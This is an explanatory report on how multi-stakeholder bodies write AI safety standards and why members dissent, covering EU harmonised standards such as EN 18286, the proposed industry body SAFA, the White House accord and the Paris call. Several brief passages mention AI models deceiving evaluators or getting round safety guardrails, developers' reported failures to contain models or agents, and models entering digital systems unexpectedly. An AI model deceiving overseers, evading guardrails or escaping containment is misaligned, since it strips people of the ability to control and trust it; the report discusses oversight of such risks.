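# Multi-stakeholder standards bodies for AI safety and why their members dissent

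## What AI safety standards are and who writes them

AI safety standards are published documents that set out how organisations should build, test, document or run AI systems to reduce harm. Committees write most of them, and a committee may include AI developers, civil servants, academics, trade unionists and consumer advocates. Members rarely all want the same text, and some end up rejecting what the committee produces. Whether their rejection changes anything depends a good deal on the kind of document and the kind of body that wrote it.

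### Standards, laws, codes and company policies

In the broad sense, a standard is a published document of agreed requirements or guidance, which nobody has to follow unless a law or contract makes it binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* defines the term more narrowly, as a technical specification for repeated or continuous use, "with which compliance is not compulsory", that a recognised standardisation body has adopted. The recognised bodies are ISO, IEC and ITU internationally, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe, and the national bodies that EU governments notify to the European Commission. A safety text that three AI companies publish together is therefore not a standard in EU law, though it may be one in ordinary speech.

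In the usual account of how standards relate to laws, legislators set the goals, which is a political decision that binds everyone, and standards committees work out the technical detail. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), a set of slides by two consultants at Denmark's national standards body (the organisation that represents a country in international and European standardisation and casts its vote), describes this division. It is hard to maintain for AI. The European Commission has requested standards on human oversight, accuracy and data quality, among other things, to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Whoever specifies how much human oversight is enough also decides how much risk other people will bear, which looks a lot like a political decision.

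In the EU, a code of practice is a voluntary text that developers of general-purpose models (models with many uses, like the kind behind ChatGPT) can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission treats codes and standards as similar practical tools, but only standards carry the legal advantage of a presumption of conformity.

A company's own safety policy is different again, since the company writes it and can change it alone. In practice, codes and policies depend on each other. The EU code for general-purpose models requires each signatory whose models pose systemic risk to write its own Safety and Security Framework, and specifies some of its contents. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one measure requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk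 ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The publication focuses on that measure because it most needs clarification. So the parties can agree on a text and still leave much of its meaning to the companies that apply it.

### How a voluntary text gains force

Standards gain the most force through law. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests to support a law. If the result satisfies the Commission, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

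The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so Article 17 obliges a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, checking and monitoring its product. The firm can write its own procedures and argue that they suffice, or it can follow EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the Commission has now cited this standard. A firm that follows it is therefore presumed to comply with Article 17, and a regulator who thinks the firm's procedures inadequate has to show why. The presumption covers only Article 17, so it does not establish that the software is accurate or that a human can overrule it.

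ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, helps an organisation set up a system for managing AI. The European Commission does not treat it as a substitute for EN 18286, because its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

Late standards can also delay a binding law, even though following the standards is voluntary. EU legislators postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of harmonised standards.

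Outside legislation, standards get their force from commercial pressure, though the evidence for this in AI is weaker. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, which makes ignoring it a breach. Public buyers can do the same, and Article 14 of the European Union's standardisation regulation covers their use of technical specifications for information technology. Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* predicts that another voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, may become a benchmark for regulators and customers. This is a lawyer's forecast about a new text, but it is plausible because companies that buy AI need some standard to judge it by and seldom want to devise their own.

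Auditors also need clauses to check. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, describes the draft of EN 18286 as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. The draft's mandatory clauses use "shall", which marks a requirement in standards drafting, while "should" marks a recommendation. Changing one verb can therefore determine whether an auditor can enforce a clause.

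### Four kinds of forum

A forum is multi-stakeholder when at least two of industry, government, research and civil society help write its text. Its convener is whoever founds it, sets its mandate and appoints its drafters. Forums for AI safety fall roughly into four kinds.

Formal standards organisations have the most settled procedures. Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, share an AI committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Each participating country has one vote, according to the committee's chair, Wael Diab. Other organisations can join as liaisons, and ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the OECD among them.

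JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes the AI Act's standards. It also adopts SC 42's work where it fits (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial Intelligence*). Individual experts join through a mirror committee, the national group that decides how a country's standards body will comment and vote. adamleonsmith counts another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status that can comment on drafts, including trade unions and equality bodies (*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*).

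IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes its own standards and has liaison status at SC 42. It is not on the EU's list of recognised bodies, so an IEEE text would have to pass through a European organisation before it could become a harmonised standard.

Even in the formal organisations, giving everyone a seat does not ensure equal influence. HLF Workstream 4's *Alignment between European and International standards* (2025) identifies European companies and their experts as the main funders of standards. The HLF is an EU forum of governments, industry associations and societal groups.

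Governments convene the second kind themselves. In 2024 NIST, the US government's agency for measurement and standards, brought companies, universities and nonprofits into a consortium to help it develop guidelines and measurement methods for AI safety. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and invited developers, researchers and civil society to comment.

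Membership nonprofits are less formal than traditional standards bodies. Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, brings companies together with academics and advocacy groups to write guidance that members may adopt or ignore. Its dependence on corporate money has been contentious, and at least one advocacy group has resigned.

Bodies that developers run alone are not multi-stakeholder, but they make a useful comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes work on safety practices for the most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, modelled on the American regulator that oversees brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI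 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan who expected the body to launch by early 2027, without government oversight.

The companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House told them to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays The Information's reporting. The planners were also arguing over whether the new body should test models itself, alongside the US government's testing centre. Disagreement evidently continues when civil society is left out, though over a narrower range of issues.

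### Two meanings of "safety"

Members of these forums use the word "safety" for two concerns. One is harm to people's health and rights from systems already in use. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) takes this view, describing a high-risk system as one that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The other is large-scale harm from the most capable models, which might help someone build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack that nobody can contain.

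The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The work is divided the same way, with JTC 21's standards covering high-risk systems and the code of practice covering general-purpose models.

The two worries overlap (a cyberattack on a hospital harms patients' health), but people argue for them with different evidence and hold different companies responsible. People worried about biased hiring can look at a hiring system's record and ask the firm that sells the system to change it. Those worried about catastrophe want the developer of the underlying model to be required to act before there is any record, so they have to argue from tests and forecasts.

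Suppose the recruitment firm has built its ranking software on another company's general-purpose model, and a committee is considering a draft like EN 18286. A delegate from an equality body may be fairly content, because the draft would require the firm to document its decisions, control the product throughout its life and monitor it for problems after sale. These duties help a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination. The draft offers almost nothing to a researcher who fears that the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid, because it governs the recruitment firm's procedures and places no duty on the model's developer. Tightening the clauses would not help, since the researcher objects to the draft's scope. A text on systemic risk may satisfy the researcher but would leave the applicant no better off.

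### The forms dissent takes

In this report, dissent means open rejection of a forum's process or result by a member or affiliated group, through an objection, a negative vote, a refusal to sign or a resignation. A member who complains privately but accepts the text is not dissenting, and neither is an outside critic. For example, the Ombudswoman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, was scrutinising the process from outside when she asked the Commission for more transparency around AI standard-setting (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

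How a member can dissent depends on the forum. Under Article 10 of the European Union's standardisation regulation, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested. A trade union or an AI company whose expert takes part can object and comment, but it has to persuade a national mirror committee to get a negative vote. Formal standardisation also works by consensus, which does not require unanimity, so a text can pass despite an objection. A developer can publicly refuse to sign a code of practice, but an advocacy group that commented on the same drafts does not have that option. In a membership nonprofit, a member's strongest option is to resign.

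Members may also object to the procedure even if they accept the text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to let a small drafting group finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

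### From convening to adoption

The order of steps is much the same everywhere, though the last ones differ. EN 18286 went through the full European sequence:

1. **Convening.** The Commission issued its request for AI standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it.
2. **Filling the seats.** Experts came in through their national standards bodies, while liaison organisations joined without a vote.
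3. **Fixing the scope.** The Commission's request set out which legal requirements the standards should cover. For EN 18286 that meant Article 17.
4. **Drafting.** A working group of JTC 21 wrote the text. Commission officials may attend such meetings as observers and counsellors, but they do not draft.
5. **Public enquiry.** This is the round of comments and a first vote on the draft. It opened on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025).
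6. **Formal vote.** The national bodies' final vote on the revised text closed on 11 June 2026, by the record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and adoption followed on 12 July.
7. **Citation.** The Commission checked the standard against the Act and cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the legal effect to 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request.

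Participants in a code of practice do not formally vote on it. The drafters finish the text, the Commission decides whether to endorse it, and each developer then decides whether to sign. Members can dissent at any of these stages, and some do so after adoption. Under Article 11 of the European Union's regulation, only member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, so a company or advocacy group that still rejects the text after adoption has to persuade one of them to act.

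## Choosing who convenes the forum

The convener decides what the forum is for, who drafts the text and who pays, usually before the other members have joined. Members who dislike those choices can do little later except object or leave. In the United States, much of the 2026 argument about AI safety standards has been over who should convene the forum.

Even the heads of the leading developers disagree over whether the government alone should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three of their proposals in July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that industry funds and the federal government oversees. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international forum under US leadership, modeled on the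 International Atomic Energy Agency. All three would regulate only frontier models, the small class of the most capable ones.

### What each kind of convener brings

Developers have the advantage in expertise and money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that few people can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way and that private companies increasingly employ them. Testing also requires access to the models, which developers currently grant at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Any other convener therefore sees only what the developers choose to show, unless a law or contract requires more access.

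Only governments can change the law, but they are not always steady conveners. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the director of the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), left in July 2026. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Any government would find this problem awkward, since the people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that industry insiders complain CAISI lacks the expertise and funding for its job. They may be right, though some of them are planning an alternative. A new administration can also rewrite a forum's mandate,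 as happened to the NIST consortium.

Governments can act quickly, but they don't always follow a known procedure. In June 2026, a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company then negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

A formal standards organisation has a settled procedure and no single developer controls it, but it is slow, as the long wait for EN 18286 showed. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests updating the tests for frontier models every quarter to start with, and no formal committee works at that pace. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date. Requirements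 for processes change more slowly than tests do, so a formal organisation could plausibly write the requirements while another body maintains the tests, though it would have no power of its own to enforce the requirements.

Nguyen and colleagues think nonprofits look like the natural choice for a neutral convener, which industry cannot supply for itself. They want a small coalition to draft the design, including a research institution with defence credentials, a civil-society technology group and specialists in measurement. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". A contract would tie each company's multi-year funding to access to its models, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. This is probably the best answer on independence, but the proposal does not name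 an outside funder, and a nonprofit could not compel a developer to sign the contract.

Conveners can also divide the job, as the European Commission did when it had independent experts draft its code of practice. Hassabis proposed another division, with industry providing the money and staff and the government providing the power.

### Hassabis's proposal and the FINRA model

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026. The new body would set thresholds on benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would voluntarily share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was at stake.

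The body would at first consult developers on the tests, but Hassabis wants it to learn to write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could release it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

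Most of the money would come from industry, because testing on this scale needs highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board to balance the industry funding. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

The weak point of Hassabis's proposal is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing, because he does not say who would judge the process effective, or by when. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads research at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but asked for a precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

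Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, all funded by member fees. Public members must outnumber industry representatives on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

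Even with this supervision, FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to warn investors about high-risk firms by labeling them "restricted", but it didn't label any firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may be inclined to find lapses, and one year is a short trial. Still, we would expect this pattern if a regulator were reluctant to punish the firms that fund it.

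The FINRA model would face further problems in AI. Brokers' rules mostly concern conduct that regulators have policed for decades, whereas Nguyen and colleagues write that AI assessment has no settled science, models outgrow the benchmarks, and results carry unreported uncertainty. They add that a FINRA inspection has never uncovered a national security secret. A body that tested every frontier model before release would regularly uncover such secrets, giving foreign spies good reason to target it.

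### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's essay prompted Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to start discussing a joint body, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The federal half of the plan also looked achievable in July, when Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a body under the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. But the draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to reporting by The Information that Stan (2026) recounts in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese account of the same reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

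The three companies carried on without the government. They provisionally call their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside testers who examine models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

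SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners do not expect the first round to include Meta or most open-source developers, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules have not been settled, and Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

Losing federal oversight changes the plan a good deal. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that self-regulation works at FINRA only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA has no equivalent overseer. If SAFA wrote a weak rule, no outside authority would be responsible for rejecting it. If a developer refused to submit a model, SAFA could complain or perhaps expel the developer. A government would have to impose Hassabis's second stage, in which a model must pass before release, so SAFA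 is left with roughly the voluntary stage that Bengio thought insufficient.

As of early December 2026, SAFA still appears to be a plan. The companies' firmest public statement is still OpenAI's confirmation of 15 September, reported by The Straits Times. The name, the tasks and the hoped-for launch around the turn of the year come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information. They said a working group was still considering candidates for chief executive, some of whom had not yet been approached. In mid-October, Austin was still describing SAFA as a body the companies were building. Since then, neither the companies nor any established news outlet appears to have announced a launch or a chief executive.

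### Objections, and what the developers say in reply

Perhaps the harshest attack is Aidan Gomez's essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, dated 13 September 2026. Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant American companies writing them, an arrangement he calls a cartel. His main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975, by his account, the SEC gave official status to three rating firms and never published the criteria a fourth would have to meet. The firms charged the issuers whose securities they rated. There were still only three firms 25 years later, and they went on to give subprime mortgage securities the highest rating before the financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues, who are fairly open to the FINRA model, draw the same comparison.

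Hassabis had answered part of this in advance. Under his proposal, any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a model that met the benchmarks, and models below that level, for example from startups or universities, would be exempt. On paper this addresses the fear that the body would shut smaller rivals out of the market, but not the credit-rating comparison, which is about companies paying those who assess them. Hassabis defends industry funding as the way to pay for talent and computing power, but that does not remove the conflict of interest. The reported plan for SAFA may make it worse, because a body founded by three developers would decide who is qualified to audit them.

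Zuckerberg objects that the industry does not need a joint body at all. Scripps News cites a Politico report that he advised President Trump against the idea in a phone call during the summer. Meta's position, according to ETV Bharat, is that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of September's events, includes one recent example that supports him. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests, without any standards body requiring it.

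The developers reply that competition is stronger than those incentives. Hassabis describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta itself all confirmed that same month that they had failed to contain models or agents, which supports his side. Cancelling a release protects customers, but it does not help when a model does damage during testing. The developers seem to have the stronger argument, but it supports some kind of outside check, which need not be a body of their own.

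Competition law raises another difficulty. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that frontier developers can coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce US competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or using rules to protect the leading companies.

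Amodei answers that the waiver would be narrow, which is more reassuring for some kinds of coordination than for others. Agreeing on a common test for help with biological weapons does little harm to a competitor. But Hassabis's proposal also allows for a coordinated slowdown, in which rivals agree to release better products more slowly, and competition law normally exists to prevent such agreements. The two activities probably need separate permissions, and the case for allowing the common test is much easier to make.

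The White House accord of September 2026 may have given the companies some of what they wanted. It approves regular meetings where they set safety standards, and Austin thinks this looks like a soft antitrust waiver. The companies can't depend on it, because the administration can tolerate the coordination it likes and threaten to prosecute the rest. Ferguson attended the signing, disclosed the next morning that the FTC was investigating several of the signatories, and days later joined the task force that manages the government's relations with them.

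Austin objects that a handful of executives and officials are making the decisions in private meetings, with no seat for the public. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that people want standards from someone other than the developers, but it does not show that they want to help write them. The case for public participation is a separate argument about legitimacy.

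Hassabis's proposal again comes closest to a reply from the developers. He would fill most of the board with independent experts, though he concedes that technologists alone should not decide questions about values and the economy. On this view, testing is technical work that experts should do. That is reasonable, since a consumer advocate is unlikely to improve the design of a cybersecurity test, but somebody also has to choose which harms to test for. Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public interest organisations and allied governments. Hassabis's list of board members includes industry, government, open-source developers and eminent scientists, but nobody whose job is to speak for the people affected.

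### The White House accord and the Paris call

While the three companies were planning SAFA, governments arranged two agreements of their own. Both are sets of promises rather than standards, but they show what a government can get developers to accept without passing a law.

President Trump gathered the heads of AI companies in Washington on 29 September 2026 to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, but Microsoft did not. The accord is voluntary and mostly asks each company to control itself, as the headline of Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) indicates. This may be why Meta could sign it while Zuckerberg opposed a joint standards body.

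On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's task force, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

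An outsider will be able to check whether a company has announced its process on time. Checking whether the process works is harder, because the company hires the auditor and its own board reviews the results. None of the agreed milestones requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

President Emmanuel Macron of France convened the second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Its premise, in the text published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the signatories:

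- six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain and Japan, whose countries are also missing from the list of signatories. Japan's prime minister stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

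Cohere signed alongside two companies that Gomez had accused eight weeks earlier of forming a cartel. This fits his claim that he accepts having rules but objects to who writes them.

The Paris call promises outsiders considerably more than the accord does. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the main commitments. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. If all this happened, a researcher or journalist could compare developers' results, which the accord gives them no way to do.

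It may not happen soon. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable and no sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA is not on the list of signatories, so its complaint is outside criticism rather than dissent in the sense used here.

Of the three companies behind SAFA, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements and Google signed only the American one. In September, Anthropic decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, a first for a major model, according to Fladgate. Two months later, it promised in the Paris agreement to let qualified independent experts evaluate its models. As ABC Color reports the commitment, it does not specify which experts or whether they must evaluate a model before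 release, so Anthropic could probably withhold another model from the institute until release and still claim to have met the commitment.

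## Filling the seats and paying for participation

A convener can invite everyone and still get a lopsided committee, because somebody has to pay for each member's time. In formal standardisation, national standards bodies choose the members instead of the convener. They pick the experts for both JTC 21, which writes the AI Act's standards, and SC 42, its international counterpart. Each national body follows its own rules, and none is responsible for a committee's overall balance.

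### The national route

Suppose a lawyer at a Dutch disability charity wants to influence the AI Act's standard on risk management. She would normally go through these steps:

1. She applies to NEN, the Dutch standards body, to join its AI committee. National bodies set their own conditions, and some charge a fee.
2. In this mirror committee, she can argue over the Dutch comments on JTC 21's drafts and over the Dutch vote.
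3. NEN nominates her as an expert to one of JTC 21's five working groups.
4. In the working group, she proposes wording and answers objections alongside experts from other countries.
5. When the draft goes out to public enquiry and later to a formal vote, she returns to the mirror committee. If she failed to change the text, she can still try to persuade her Dutch colleagues to vote against it.

She can join SC 42 in much the same way, since NEN also represents the Netherlands at ISO and can nominate her there. She may need both seats, because SC 42 leads the work on the standard for logging (the records an AI system keeps of its own operation) and JTC 21 follows it. A charity that can afford only the European meetings would join the work on that text late.

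Most people join a national mirror committee and go no further. According to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, more than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in JTC 21's plenary meeting in May 2025, while the national mirror committees had over 1,000 specialists. A company with offices in several countries can apply to several mirror committees, but a small charity can usually apply to only one.

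People and organisations in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can still comment during the public enquiry even if they have not joined their national body, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. Commenting costs little, but by then the working group has settled the structure of the text, and some countries close their consultation before the general deadline.

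### Entering without a national body

An organisation that works across Europe can instead apply for liaison status, which carries no vote. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, both attended the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025 in their own names. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, sent people in their national delegations. Joining a national delegation is harder to arrange, but it brings an organisation closer to a vote.

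The EU's standardisation regulation gives a stronger position to four kinds of interest: small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. Its Annex III sets the criteria for a European body that wants to represent one of them. Four organisations currently qualify, and all four follow JTC 21's work, according to the European Commission:

- Small Business Standards (SBS)
- ANEC, for consumers
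- ECOS, for the environment
- the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)

These seats carry some influence. The Commission consults the four organisations before it requests a standard. When it circulated a draft request for AI standards in 2022, ETUC sat in the group that prepared the response and also submitted its own comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*. SBS leads Working Group 2, which wrote EN 18286 and is now writing the risk management standard. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly observes.

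The four have no vote either. According to the Commission, they see their patchy presence at national level, where the votes are decided, as a weakness.

### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the employers of 143 JTC 21 members, and Euronews (2025) reported the results in January. Companies supplied 54 of the members and consultancies 24, together 55%. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Civil society supplied 9%, or about 13 people, roughly as many as those four companies combined.

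JTC 21's member list shows only which national body appointed each expert, so CEO must have traced their employers by other means. CEO also covered only 143 members, well short of the 300 or more experts who gathered in Stavanger four months later. If the people it missed were mostly academics, for example, its percentages could be quite inaccurate.

The Commission, however, says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cites the results of a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness task group sent to the experts in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate, and readers need a login to see the results. People who care about inclusiveness may also be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

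The two figures may conflict less than they appear to. CEO counted consultants as industry, but many could reasonably call themselves independent. Counting the 24 consultancy members as independent lowers CEO's industry total to 54 out of 143, or 38%, leaving a majority from outside industry. So the dispute depends largely on whom the consultants work for, and JTC 21 does not make them disclose their clients. The label "civil society" is almost as loose, since ETUC's newsletter applies it to SBS, which represents businesses.

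A headcount also doesn't show how much work each person can do. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could afford it. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money. CEO's figures count one person for an expert whose colleagues read the drafts and prepare the comments, and also one for an academic who works alone, so groups with equal numbers could still have unequal influence.

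The year before the AI Act passed, Galvagna (2023) wrote *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper on civil society participation for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. She observed that EU policymakers appeared to rely on standards for detailed guidance on fundamental rights, yet the standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret those rights. She based her argument on what the Act requires of these bodies rather than on a count of who attends. Gornet's interviews support the point about expertise, because the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists who had to write it into standards.

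Comparable figures for SC 42 are hard to find. Actual attendance is hard to infer from its list of liaison organisations, which only shows who may attend.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

While CEO was finishing the count, it raised its concerns with the Commission. The European Commission (2025) answered that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards organisations produce them, and that it could only review the finished drafts and decide whether to endorse them. In May 2025 CEO asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. CEO complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, and in August the Commission replied that it did not hold this information. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to the case record in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness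 and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2025).

The complaint rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor the work on them in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. CEO argued that the drafting should therefore be open as well. It called for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents to be made public, and for a better balance of interests among the drafters.

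In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission partly changed its position. It accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail, and it listed seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. But it still opposed publishing drafts or minutes. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not cover them, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

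The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude the companies that build AI systems, which hold much of the technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to adopt all the rules, but it is little reason to refuse the request for disclosure, since JTC 21 could make its experts name their employers and clients without excluding anybody.

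The Ombudswoman accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and what it does to make the process inclusive, but she still thought transparency needed attention. In a letter published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

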